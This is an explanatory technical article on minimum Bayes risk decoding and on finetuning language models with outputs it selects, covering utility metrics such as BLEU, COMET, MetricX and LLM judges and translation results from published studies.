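# Finetuning language models with minimum Bayes risk objectives

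## Choosing the output with the highest expected quality

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) finetuning trains a language model on outputs that MBR decoding has selected or ranked. MBR decoding draws many outputs from a model for the same input, compares each with the others and keeps the one that scores best on average. It often gives better text than the usual decoding methods, but it takes a lot of computation for every input. Finetuning moves that computation into training, in the hope that the model can then produce similar text in a single pass. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues at Google proposed the method for machine translation in *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023), and other groups have since tried it on general chat models.

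All of this training depends on the selection rule, which answers a problem in the way language models ordinarily produce text.

### From probabilities to a piece of text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given an input x (a sentence to translate, say) and the tokens written so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text:

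$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here y is the output, y_t is its t-th token, and T is its length. The model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs, and a separate procedure, called decoding, selects one output from it.

The traditional aim of decoding is to find the most probable output, or mode. This is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Checking every possible text is infeasible, so programs approximate the search. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, which can miss the mode. Suppose the first token is "It" with probability 0.6 or "The" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "It" but 0.9 after "The". Greedy search chooses "It" and ends with an output of probability 0.18, although starting with "The" can give one of probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk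 by extending several partial outputs in parallel and dropping the least probable ones. A beam of width two would have found the more probable output here.

Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of searching for the most probable output. Repeated runs therefore give different texts, and an output with probability 0.3 appears in about three runs out of ten. Common variants discard very improbable tokens before each draw (epsilon sampling, with a threshold such as 0.02) or use a temperature below 1 to favour more probable tokens.

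### Why the most probable output can be a poor one

By 2019, researchers in neural machine translation had found that beam search tended to produce translations that were too short. Wider beams, which search more thoroughly for the mode, often made quality worse, and Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne had shown that the true mode was in many cases the empty string. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed much of the problem to searching for the mode at all, whereas most earlier explanations had focused on flaws in the models or their training.

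Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and drew 1,000 samples for every sentence. On the standard test sets, the distinct translations among those samples covered an average of 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability for German, and less than 1% for the other two languages. All 1,000 samples differed from one another for 41.5% to 87.3% of the sentences, depending on the language pair and direction. The beam search output was among the samples for fewer than half of the German test sentences and fewer than a tenth of the Nepali and Sinhala ones. They concluded that in distributions this flat, "the mode can be considered essentially arbitrary."

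The most probable output can be the empty string, even when good translations together hold nearly all the probability. A sentence has thousands of acceptable translations, which split the probability between them, so an empty output with a probability of one in a thousand can be more probable than any one of them. In the experiments, when the empty string appeared among the 1,000 samples for a sentence, it appeared about once.

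Low probability does not by itself make the mode bad. If all the most probable outputs were good translations, choosing arbitrarily among them would do no harm. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) makes a different case against the mode. It accepts that the mode is inadequate, but examines what causes bad modes and leaves open whether MAP-type methods can be useful despite them.

Plain sampling doesn't solve the problem either. Eikema and Aziz found that samples as a group resembled human translations reasonably well in length and choice of words, and more closely than beam search outputs did. Yet using a single sample as the translation scored up to 14.4 points below beam search on METEOR, a metric that matches words against a human translation. When they used the human translation to pick the best of 30 samples, the result beat beam search in most cases. The model's samples therefore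 did include good translations, but there was still no way to find them without a human translation.

### The minimum Bayes risk rule

MBR decoding lets the model's own outputs do the work of the missing human translation. It needs a utility metric u(y, r), a function that scores an output y against a reference r, with higher scores for better outputs. Ordinarily r is a text that a person wrote. The MBR rule averages over the texts the model might have written:

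$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, u(y, r)$$

The sum is the expected utility of y. Each possible output r serves as a reference, weighted by its probability, and the rule returns the y with the highest sum.

In decision theory, a loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, and risk is the average loss expected under uncertainty. If the loss is the negative of the utility, the output with the lowest risk has the highest expected utility. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* that choosing this output assumes the model's distribution is a good substitute for the true one, which nobody knows.

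MBR and MAP can choose different outputs. For example, suppose a model has four possible translations of a sign on a shop door: A, B, C and D. B, C and D are paraphrases, and any two of them score 0.8 against each other on the utility metric. A has a different meaning and scores 0.2 against each of the others. Every output scores 1 against itself.

| Output | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
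| A: "The shop shuts at six" | 0.30 | 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.44 |
| B: "The shop opens at six" | 0.26 | 0.26 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.672 |
| C: "The store opens at six" | 0.24 | 0.24 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.46 × 0.8 = 0.668 |
| D: "The shop opens at 6 o'clock" | 0.20 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.66 |

MAP decoding picks A, the most probable single output, even though the model puts 70% of its probability on "opens" and only 30% on "shuts". Three wordings share the 70%, and MAP decoding counts each one separately. MBR decoding picks B because the utility metric gives each of the three wordings credit for its similarity to the other two.

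MBR's choice depends on the metric. Sentences A and B share four of their five words, and a crude word-matching metric might give 0.8 to every pair of different sentences in the table, including pairs with A. The expected utility would then be 0.86 for A and 0.852 for B, so MBR would also pick A. In the extreme case, the metric gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The expected utility of an output is then its probability, so MAP decoding is MBR decoding with a very strict metric, as Eikema and Aziz note.

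Majority voting is another special case. For a math problem, one can sample many solutions, extract the final answer from each, and return the most common one. In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) describe this as MBR with an exact match on the extracted answer. They give the same interpretation of the "consensus" results that developers report for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

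### Estimating expected utility from samples

Real models have far more than four possible outputs. The exact rule would need a search over all of them for the best y and, for each y, a sum over all of them again. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues call it "doubly intractable". The practical version draws N samples from the model and uses them for both jobs:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in H} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, r_j)$$

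H is the set of candidates, the sampled outputs from which the rule may choose. The r_j are pseudo-references, sampled outputs that stand in for human references. Usually the same N samples serve as both. The scores form a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, and the rule chooses the candidate whose row has the highest average. The formula doesn't need to include probabilities, because more likely outputs appear more often among the samples and so count more in the average. MBR decoding can therefore be used with a model whose interface returns only text.

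The estimate is noisy when N is small. In the shop example, four draws might be A, A, B and C. A then averages 0.6, against 0.55 for B and C, so the rule picks A, which has the wrong meaning. This requires A to make up roughly half of the sample, which becomes less likely as the sample grows. The order of B, C and D will keep changing from one sample to the next because their expected utilities differ by at most 0.012, but these changes barely affect the quality of the output. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, cites a result that, under mild assumptions, the expected utility of the selected output improves with the number of samples at a rate of 1/√N, so using four times as many samples halves the bound on the error.

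Two limits remain however many samples the model draws. The first is that the rule can only return a text the model has sampled. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts this with structured answers. For many of those, one can compute the best answer directly, even if it was not sampled, but there is no tractable way to average free text. The second limit is bias in the samples. Jinnai pictures the samples as a cloud in which distance means low utility, so MBR selects a candidate near the centre. If a model tends to write sentences that are too short, the centre of its cloud will be too short as well.

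The first results with this sampled version on neural translation models were mixed. Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples, with METEOR as the utility. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets together, MBR beat beam search 26.0 to 24.3, but the gain came entirely from translation out of English, and MBR was slightly behind on translation into English. On German, MBR lost 34.4 to 37.1. The comparison also favoured MBR because METEOR was used both to select the outputs and to score them. Stronger evidence came from work using metrics trained on human ratings. Finkelstein and colleagues report that, in a 2022 Google study, MBR decoding with such metrics clearly beat beam search in the judgement of human experts.

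### How best-of-N differs

Best-of-N decoding also draws N samples, but it scores each one using only the input and that sample, without real or stand-in references, and keeps the highest-scoring one. In translation, the scorer is a quality estimation (QE) metric, and the method is usually called QE reranking.

In the shop example, best-of-N would ignore how the model divides its probability between "opens" and "shuts". Once all four outputs are in the sample, only their scores matter. If the scores correctly reflect the meaning of the original sign, best-of-N will choose a correct output even when most samples are wrong, which MBR with the utilities above cannot do. But if the scorer overrates an odd output, best-of-N may choose it, because similarity to the other samples doesn't affect the choice.

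In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared MBR with best-of-N, using Prometheus-2-7B to score outputs for both. Prometheus is an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, and it can work with or without a reference. They drew 30 samples per prompt from each of five Llama chat models and measured how often the selected answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. MBR raised the average win rate by 3.62 percentage points over greedy search, and best-of-N raised it by 1.74. Beam search, which looks more thoroughly for the most probable output, lowered it by half a point. Since the judge was the same, the difference between MBR and best-of-N comes from the pseudo-references. LLM judges are known to grade less accurately without a reference answer, and even a model's own unverified answers seem to partly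 make up for the lack of one.

Results in translation are less uniform. Finkelstein and colleagues tested both methods on a small English–German model and graded the outputs with a learned metric that neither method had used for selection. Beam search scored 57.79, QE reranking 59.21 and MBR 59.35. With PaLM-2 Bison, a much stronger model, greedy search scored 63.23 and MBR 63.76, while QE reranking scored lower, at 60.86. The cause is hard to identify because the results cover only one language pair and the two methods used different scorers. The results fit the view of Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues that the better choice depends on how good the generator is relative to the model that scores its outputs. Samples from a strong generator make good pseudo-references and leave a separate scorer less to correct.

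### Origins in speech and translation

MBR decoding is older than neural language models. It entered language processing through speech recognition, where the standard decision rule minimises the chance of getting the whole sentence wrong, but evaluations count wrong words. Under the standard rule, a transcript with one error is as wrong as a transcript with ten. *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*, by Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney, describes this mismatch and notes that in experiments the two criteria often lead to the same transcript.

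By 1997, according to *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, Andreas Stolcke and colleagues were minimising expected word error over a recogniser's list of N best hypotheses. Vaibhava Goel and William Byrne extended the idea to other measures of error, and in 2000 they used it to improve the tagging of names in recognised speech. Their work is usually cited for MBR decoding. *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel, Kumar and Byrne, 2004) made the search easier by cutting the recogniser's graph of alternative hypotheses into segments.

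Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, brought the rule to translation. They defined some losses that compared only strings of words and others that took account of word alignments or the syntax of the two sentences, then tested the resulting decoders from Chinese into English. They concluded that MBR decoding could tune a translation system for a particular loss. These early systems generally took their candidates from the top of the model's ranking. The first attempts at MBR in neural translation did the same with beam search, so their candidates shared the peculiarities of the mode, the model's most probable output. Eikema and Aziz used unbiased samples instead.

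MBR decoding has been an active research subject in 2025 and 2026, with a wide range of uses. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) describe recent work as aimed mainly at making it faster or improving its output. Researchers have also returned to using it for speech recognition. Jinnai found that it beat beam search in most of the settings he tried with modern recognisers, often with as few as four to eight samples. Beam search is still the dominant method for speech recognition, and the amount of computation MBR decoding needs is the main obstacle to using it in real time.

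### The cost of comparing every pair

When the n candidates also serve as pseudo-references, MBR decoding needs about n² calls to the utility metric for each input, while best-of-N needs n calls. With 256 candidates, that is 65,536 calls compared with 256. Both methods also have to generate the candidates.

Finkelstein and colleagues timed both methods with 256 candidates per sentence. MBR scoring took about 7.65 minutes per sentence on a TPUv4, one of Google's specialised chips, while QE scoring took about 4.2 seconds on the older and slower TPUv3. MBR scoring therefore took about 109 times as long, but this is only a rough guide to how much time pairwise comparison adds, because the chips and the metrics both differed. At that speed, MBR scoring alone would take about two and a half hours on a TPUv4 for a page of twenty sentences.

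One way to reduce the computation is to keep all the candidates but use fewer pseudo-references. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, fixed the number of candidates at 256 and scored them against 4, 32 or 256 pseudo-references. With a learned metric as the utility, the average score on that metric rose from 75.1 without MBR to 82.3 with four pseudo-references, and to 83.1 with either 32 or 256. With a metric that compares strings of characters, four pseudo-references did not improve on the baseline, but 32 gave most of the gain from 256. Other algorithms avoid computing the full table of scores. According to Jinnai, the best of them reduce the number of metric calls from the order of N² to the order of N log N. Another option is to draw fewer candidates. Wu and colleagues varied the number for only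 one model, and found that the gains levelled off at around 20.

Even with 20 candidates, MBR decoding requires 20 generations and about 400 comparisons before the user sees an answer, whereas greedy search requires one generation and no comparisons. When the metric is an LLM judge that writes an explanation before each score, the comparisons can easily take more compute than generating the candidates.

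This is the reason to get the gain through training instead. Finkelstein and colleagues still had to score 200,000 sentences to make one of their training sets, which took 5,000 TPUv4 chips 5.1 hours, or about 25,500 chip-hours. But a developer does this scoring once, before the model goes into use, and every later translation needs only an ordinary beam or greedy search.

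## The metrics that define quality

Because MBR's choice depends on the utility metric, a model finetuned on MBR outputs will inherit that metric's strengths and blind spots.

### Numbers, where the best answer is exact

Numerical answers show the metric's effect clearly. Suppose a model estimates the length of a journey in minutes, and five samples give 10, 10, 12, 15 and 33. With exact match as the utility, the best answer is 10 because it is the most frequent, as in majority voting.

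If the utility is the negative of the squared error, so that being wrong by 4 minutes costs 16, the best answer is the mean, which is 16. The average cost of an answer y splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(y-r_j)^2 = (y-\bar{r})^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_j-\bar{r})^2$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the samples. Only the first part depends on y, and it is zero when y equals the mean. The mean, 16, is not one of the five samples, so the practical version of MBR, which can only return a sample, would pick 15, the nearest one.

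If the utility is the negative of the absolute error, so that an answer 4 minutes off scores −4, the best answer is the median, 12. Raising the answer by a minute reduces the error for every sample above it and increases the error for the others, so the total error stops falling when as many samples lie above the answer as below it.

If the last sample were 330 instead of 33, the mean would jump to 75.4, but the median and the most frequent answer would stay the same. Each of the three is the best answer under its own metric. Choosing between them requires knowing how much a large error matters compared with several small ones, which we can't learn from the samples alone.

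Sentences have no mean or median, but the metric still determines which differences between two texts count, and by how much.

### Shared words and characters

The oldest text metrics count what an output and a reference have in common. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, uses n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words:

$$\text{BLEU}(y, r) = \min\left(1, e^{\,1-|r|/|y|}\right)\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

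Here p_n is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and |y| and |r| are the lengths of the two texts. The first factor lowers the score of an output that is shorter than its reference. BLEU was designed for whole test sets. A single sentence often shares no four-word sequence with its reference, which would make its score zero, so programs that score individual sentences usually adjust the zero counts.

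chrF does the same kind of counting with sequences of characters, usually up to six. It gives partial credit when two words differ only in their endings, which helps with languages that inflect heavily. ROUGE comes from the evaluation of summaries. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, compares single words and combines precision (the share of the output's words found in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words found in the output).

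These metrics need no training and take very little compute, but they do not represent meaning. In the earlier shop example, ROUGE-1 gives "The shop opens at six" a score of 0.8 against both "The store opens at six" and "The shop shuts at six", but only 0.73 against "The shop opens at 6 o'clock". With the same probabilities as before, MBR with ROUGE-1 still picks "The shop opens at six", which has an expected utility of 0.84. But "The shop shuts at six" comes second at 0.76, ahead of the other two sentences with "opens", at 0.74 and 0.68.

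### Similarity between embeddings

BERTScore compares an output with a reference using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. BERTScore computes an embedding for each token, taking its context into account, and matches the token with the most similar one in the other text. It averages these similarities over the output (precision) and over the reference (recall), then combines the two averages. The network was trained on ordinary text, without human ratings of quality.

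BERTScore can score "store" as a close match for "shop". It can also score "shuts" as a fairly close match for "opens", because words with opposite meanings occur in similar sentences. Neither BERTScore nor the overlap metrics take the user's request as input. If most of the samples fail to address part of the request, another sample that fails to address the same part will match them well.

Dense embedders are coarser. They turn a whole passage into a single list of numbers, mainly to help search programs find passages on a given topic. The similarity between two lists can serve as a utility, and Wu and colleagues believed they were the first to try this in MBR decoding.

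### Metrics trained on human ratings

Researchers can train translation metrics on years of human ratings, many of them from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs shared tasks. In direct assessment, raters give each translation an overall score. In MQM, professional translators mark individual errors, and the score generally drops by 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

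BLEURT predicts the rating a person would give an output, using the output and a reference but not the source sentence. COMET-22 computes embeddings of the source, the output and the reference, and combines them into one score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports that COMET-22 was trained on direct assessments from the 2017 to 2019 WMT tasks and one further collection of ratings. xCOMET, a larger related metric with up to 10.7 billion parameters, also marks where the errors are. It can evaluate an output using the source, the reference or both.

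MetricX is Google's series of translation metrics. An early version, MetricX-XXL, won the 2022 WMT metrics task. Google built MetricX-25 from Gemma 3 12B, an open language model, and trained it in two stages, first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. Each training example is labeled with its score type, so the model can predict either type.

These metrics learn from human ratings that "shuts" for "opens" is a serious error and "store" for "shop" is not. Most ratings cover widely spoken languages and common kinds of text, so the metrics can be less accurate elsewhere. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic scores with MQM scores for 60 translations of the ancient physician Galen's Greek. BLEURT had the weakest correlation, 0.32, compared with 0.60 for COMET and 0.75 for BERTScore, which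 isn't trained on ratings. The sample is small enough that the confidence intervals of metrics ranked next to each other overlap, but the gap between BLEURT and BERTScore is wide.

Learned metrics can work in languages for which they were trained on no human ratings. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), MetricX and COMET, neither of which was trained on Esperanto ratings, agreed with human judgements better than BLEU and a variant of chrF did. For translation from Spanish into Esperanto, BLEU's agreement with human judgements was close to random.

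*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of matched quality and found that their scores were biased between languages, so the same score can mean different quality in, say, German and Thai. This bias matters less for MBR, which only compares candidates for the same input in the same language. If a metric lowers every Thai translation's score by the same amount, MBR will still choose the same candidate.

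### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs only new instructions to score a cover letter or an answer to a cooking question, tasks for which a metric trained on translation ratings is of little use. Prometheus-2-7B, the judge that Wu and colleagues used most, is a version of Mistral-7B finetuned to grade like stronger models. It takes the user's request, a rubric that describes good and bad answers, the answer to grade and a reference answer. It writes an explanation and then a score from 1 to 5.

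A five-point scale is coarse. If 30 candidates each get one whole-number score, at least six must share a score. MBR eases this problem because a candidate's average over many pseudo-references can fall between whole numbers. A judge's knowledge also limits how well it can score. A reference can alert it to a wrong answer in algebra, but when the reference is also a model's answer, the judge may have to work out which of the two is right.

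### Why MBR needs a reference-based metric

BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT are reference-based metrics, with the form u(y, r). A QE metric has the form u(y, x), where x is the input. If a QE metric replaces the utility in the MBR average, every term becomes the same:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, x) = u(y, x)$$

At least part of the metric's score has to depend on the reference, though the metric can also take the source as input, as COMET-22 does. If the score doesn't depend on the reference, the other samples, which serve as pseudo-references, have no influence on the choice, and the rule becomes best-of-N.

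Like Prometheus, many metrics have both reference-based and reference-free versions. CometKiwi is a reference-free counterpart of COMET-22, trained on the same ratings. BLEURT has no reference-free version, so Finkelstein and colleagues used MetricX-XXL-QE for their reranking experiments. It has the same design as MetricX-XXL and was trained on the same ratings, but it takes the source sentence instead of the reference.

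### How well the metrics agree with people

The usual test of a metric is whether it orders two translations of the same sentence as human raters do. Either translation can be better, or they can tie, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On English–German data from WMT 2022, Finkelstein and colleagues report 57.5% accuracy for BLEURT and 59.1% for MetricX-XXL-QE. Both metrics scored 76.9% at identifying the better of two translation systems over the whole test set.

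The sentence-level result matters more for MBR, which chooses among outputs for a single input. Metrics with similar accuracy can still lead to different choices. When Finkelstein and colleagues compared scores for all 256 candidates for one sentence, MBR with BLEURT ranked them differently from MetricX-XXL-QE.

Human annotators can also score below 60%, since they disagree with one another. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English. English translation experts then revised the scores, and their average became the standard. On pairs of translations, the annotators agreed with this standard 54.7% of the time on average, and the best of them 61.3%. Tencent's own LLM judge reached 59.9%. The annotators' figures may be inflated because the standard was based on their own scores.

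Because MBR averages many comparisons, it can also tolerate some errors that vary from one pseudo-reference to the next. Averaging doesn't correct for a metric that overrates the same feature every time.

The 2025 WMT task, which covered 16 language pairs, gave an unexpected ranking. Lavie and colleagues report averages for the 14 pairs that had human references. The segment column below uses the same kind of pairwise accuracy as the 2022 figures, but on paragraph-length passages. The system column measures agreement about which of two translation systems is better, allowing for how certain the difference is. The texts and languages differ too much from those of 2022 to compare the results directly.

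| Metric | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (embedding similarity) | yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3 as judge) | yes | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | yes | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| MetricX-25-QE | no | 0.524 | 0.681 |
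| TASER-No-Ref | no | 0.499 | 0.833 |
| Sentinel-cand | no | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 as judge | no | 0.352 | 0.833 |

At the segment level, simple metrics with no training on ratings ranked highest. General-purpose LLM judges led at the system level but did badly on single segments. The differences among the top metrics are small. For scale, Sentinel-cand, which is deliberately handicapped by taking only the translation as input, still scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1.

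Lavie and colleagues looked for the cause and found that changing the system-level statistic made almost no difference. Some of the translation systems had probably used COMET or MetricX in training, which would inflate their scores on those metrics. Without these systems, COMET-22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF's hardly changed and was still ahead at 0.786. That accounts for part of the gap, but the researchers did not repeat the check at the segment level. The source texts were also longer and harder than in earlier years, and the range of languages was wider.

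Lavie and colleagues also compared language pairs that had excellent human references with pairs that had mediocre ones. Average system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower in the second group for chrF, BLEU and BERTScore, but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22. Reference quality can't be the only difference between the groups, because agreement rose by more than 0.15 for several judges that don't use references. Even so, metrics that depend closely on the wording of a reference seem more vulnerable to a bad one. chrF's lead with professional references may therefore not carry over to MBR, where the pseudo-references are unedited model outputs.

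LLM judges led at both levels in the 2026 results. The Tencent team reproduces figures from that year's WMT task for eight translation directions. The segment-level statistic is now a correlation between the differences in metric scores and in human ratings for pairs of translations. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735, both without a reference. COMET-22 scored 0.610, chrF 0.601, xCOMET-XXL 0.540 and BERTScore 0.496. Tencent's own judge TransRubric, which also runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.744 in the company's test. Newer models probably explain some of the change since 2025, but the new statistic and different test set make it hard to tell how much.

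### The same models with different utilities

Agreement with human raters is indirect evidence of how well a utility works in MBR decoding. Wu and colleagues tested several utilities directly, using the five Llama chat models and 30 samples per prompt described in the previous section. The table gives the average change in score from greedy search. The AlpacaEval score is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4, and its changes are in percentage points. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10.

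| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with a dense embedder | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Longest sample | −3.51 | −0.04 |

The AlpacaEval result differs by about 5 points between the best and worst utilities. For comparison, moving from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, with greedy search for both, raises it by 4.6 points. ROUGE did better than one might expect from a metric that only counts words and does not take the question into account. Agreement between samples evidently carries some information about quality, even when measured crudely.

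Although the embedder was a large modern model, it did worse than counting words. Wu and colleagues suggest that such models learn to make broad distinctions between passages and can't detect fine differences between answers to the same question. The embedder also tended to select longer answers, which may explain why it did worse on the length-corrected benchmark.

Prometheus improved most kinds of answer, with the largest gains in writing and smaller ones in mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains may be smaller on such tasks because fewer of the candidates are correct and because current metrics may not judge these answers well. GPT-4o, another LLM judge, scored both benchmarks, so the results may partly reflect biases that the two judges share.

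MBR's lead over best-of-N held for every judge that Wu and colleagues tried on MT-Bench:

| Judge | MBR | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.28 | +0.13 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.39 | +0.24 |
| JudgeLM-7B | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| JudgeLM-33B | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +0.41 | +0.06 |

Larger judges in the same family gave larger gains with MBR. With best-of-N, this was true of Prometheus, but JudgeLM barely improved with size and the larger Llama did slightly worse than the smaller one.

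Wu and colleagues give two explanations for MBR's lead: judges are weak at grading without a reference, and averaging smooths out their mistakes. Best-of-N uses a single score for each candidate, so one score that is too high can decide the result, whereas MBR averages scores from about 30 comparisons.

They left tests of both explanations to future work. If weak reference-free grading is the cause, MBR's advantage should shrink as judges get better at grading without references, and the 2026 translation results suggest that they are improving. If averaging is the cause, best-of-N could gain much of the same benefit without pseudo-references by grading each candidate 30 times and taking the mean. Testing this would also make the comparison fairer, since MBR used roughly 30 times as many calls to the judge in these tests.

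## Finetuning on the selected outputs

The most direct way to train on the outputs MBR selects is to treat each one as if a person had written it. Finkelstein and colleagues tested this on translation in 2023 and published the results at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. Their models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons between training sets still help to separate the effect of selection from the effects of a better teacher and more data.

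### The recipe

1. Collect inputs, such as sentences from the web. They need no human translations.
2. Sample 256 candidates for each input from a teacher model, using epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.02.
3. Keep one candidate per input. MBR finetuning uses BLEURT as the utility metric and all 256 samples as pseudo-references. QE finetuning keeps the candidate with the highest score from MetricX-XXL-QE.
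4. Finetune a student model on the pairs of input and selected output.
5. Decode the finetuned student cheaply, with greedy or beam search.

The student can start as a copy of the teacher, in which case the teacher is called a self-teacher, or it can be a different and usually smaller model. In both cases the teacher stays fixed during training, so a developer can make the training set once and reuse it for other students.

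Step 4 uses the ordinary next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta(\hat{y}^{\,i}_t \mid \hat{y}^{\,i}_1, \dots, \hat{y}^{\,i}_{t-1}, x^i)$$

Here M is the number of inputs, ŷⁱ is the output selected for input xⁱ, T_i is the length of ŷⁱ, and θ is the student's weights. The metric affects training only through the choice of ŷ.

Before each token, the model computes a raw score z for every token v in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A training step pushes each raw score in the direction

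$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = \hat{y}_t] - p_v$$

where the first term is 1 for the token in the selected output and 0 for all others. The selected token's score therefore rises, and rises most if the model thought the token unlikely. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its probability.

In the shop example from the first section, MBR decoding selected B. Suppose we treat the words as tokens and take one step of size 1 on the raw scores along sentence B. The probabilities change as follows:

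| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The shop shuts at six" | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| B: "The shop opens at six" | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| C: "The store opens at six" | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| D: "The shop opens at 6 o'clock" | 0.20 | 0.16 |

B is now the most probable output, so MAP decoding would choose it without any comparisons. The total probability of "opens" also rose from 70% to 81%. C and D lost probability even though they mean the same as B, because the loss rewards only the exact words of the selected output.

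A real model uses the same weights to score every input, so it can't adjust one sentence in isolation. Training on thousands of selected outputs therefore tends to teach it what those outputs have in common, and this can carry over to new inputs. Outputs from the model's own beam search are less useful for training because the model already gives them a high probability and they contain no new information about quality.

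### English to German in three phases

The student was a dedicated translation model with 375 million parameters, not an LLM. Finkelstein and colleagues trained it on 89.4 million sentences and then finetuned it in three phases. In the first phase, the student was its own teacher, and the inputs were 30,426 English sentences from old WMT test sets. These sentences came with human translations, so they could compare human and machine outputs for the same inputs. In the second phase, the student was still its own teacher, but the inputs were 200,000 sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The third phase used the same 200,000 sentences with a much larger teacher, Google's LLM PaLM-2 Bison.

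The table gives each student's Comet20 score on the WMT 2022 test set with beam search. Comet20 is an earlier COMET metric that was not used to select the outputs. Some runs started from the base model and others from the model already finetuned on human translations.

| Training outputs | Inputs | Start: base model | Start: model finetuned on human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 57.79 | 60.95 |
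| Own beam search | 30,000 | 57.08 | – |
| Own MBR | 30,000 | 58.02 | – |
| Own QE | 30,000 | 59.63 | – |
| Human translations | 30,000 | 60.95 | – |
| Own beam search | 200,000 | – | 60.06 |
| Own MBR | 200,000 | 59.94 | 61.49 |
| Own QE | 200,000 | 60.49 | 61.11 |
| PaLM-2 greedy | 200,000 | – | 61.61 |
| PaLM-2 QE | 200,000 | 62.34 | 62.35 |
| PaLM-2 MBR | 200,000 | 63.51 | 63.62 |

With 30,000 inputs, finetuning the student on its own MBR outputs improved it by only 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. Finetuning on its own QE outputs improved it by 1.84 points, and finetuning on human translations improved it by 3.16. With 200,000 inputs, the student's own MBR outputs improved it by 2.15 points, about two thirds of the gain from the smaller set of human translations. For a model that had already learned from human translations, self-training added only small gains that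 were not significant.

Finetuning the base model on PaLM-2's MBR outputs raised its score to 63.51, which is 2.56 points above the result with human translations. The best system in the WMT 2022 competition had scored 63.26. The base model still benefited indirectly from the human translations, because the researchers had first finetuned PaLM-2 on them.

A stronger teacher would give better training data even without MBR. Finetuning on PaLM-2's greedy outputs added 0.66 points to the model already finetuned on human translations, while finetuning on PaLM-2's MBR outputs added 2.67. About three quarters of the larger gain therefore came from choosing the outputs by MBR instead of greedy search.

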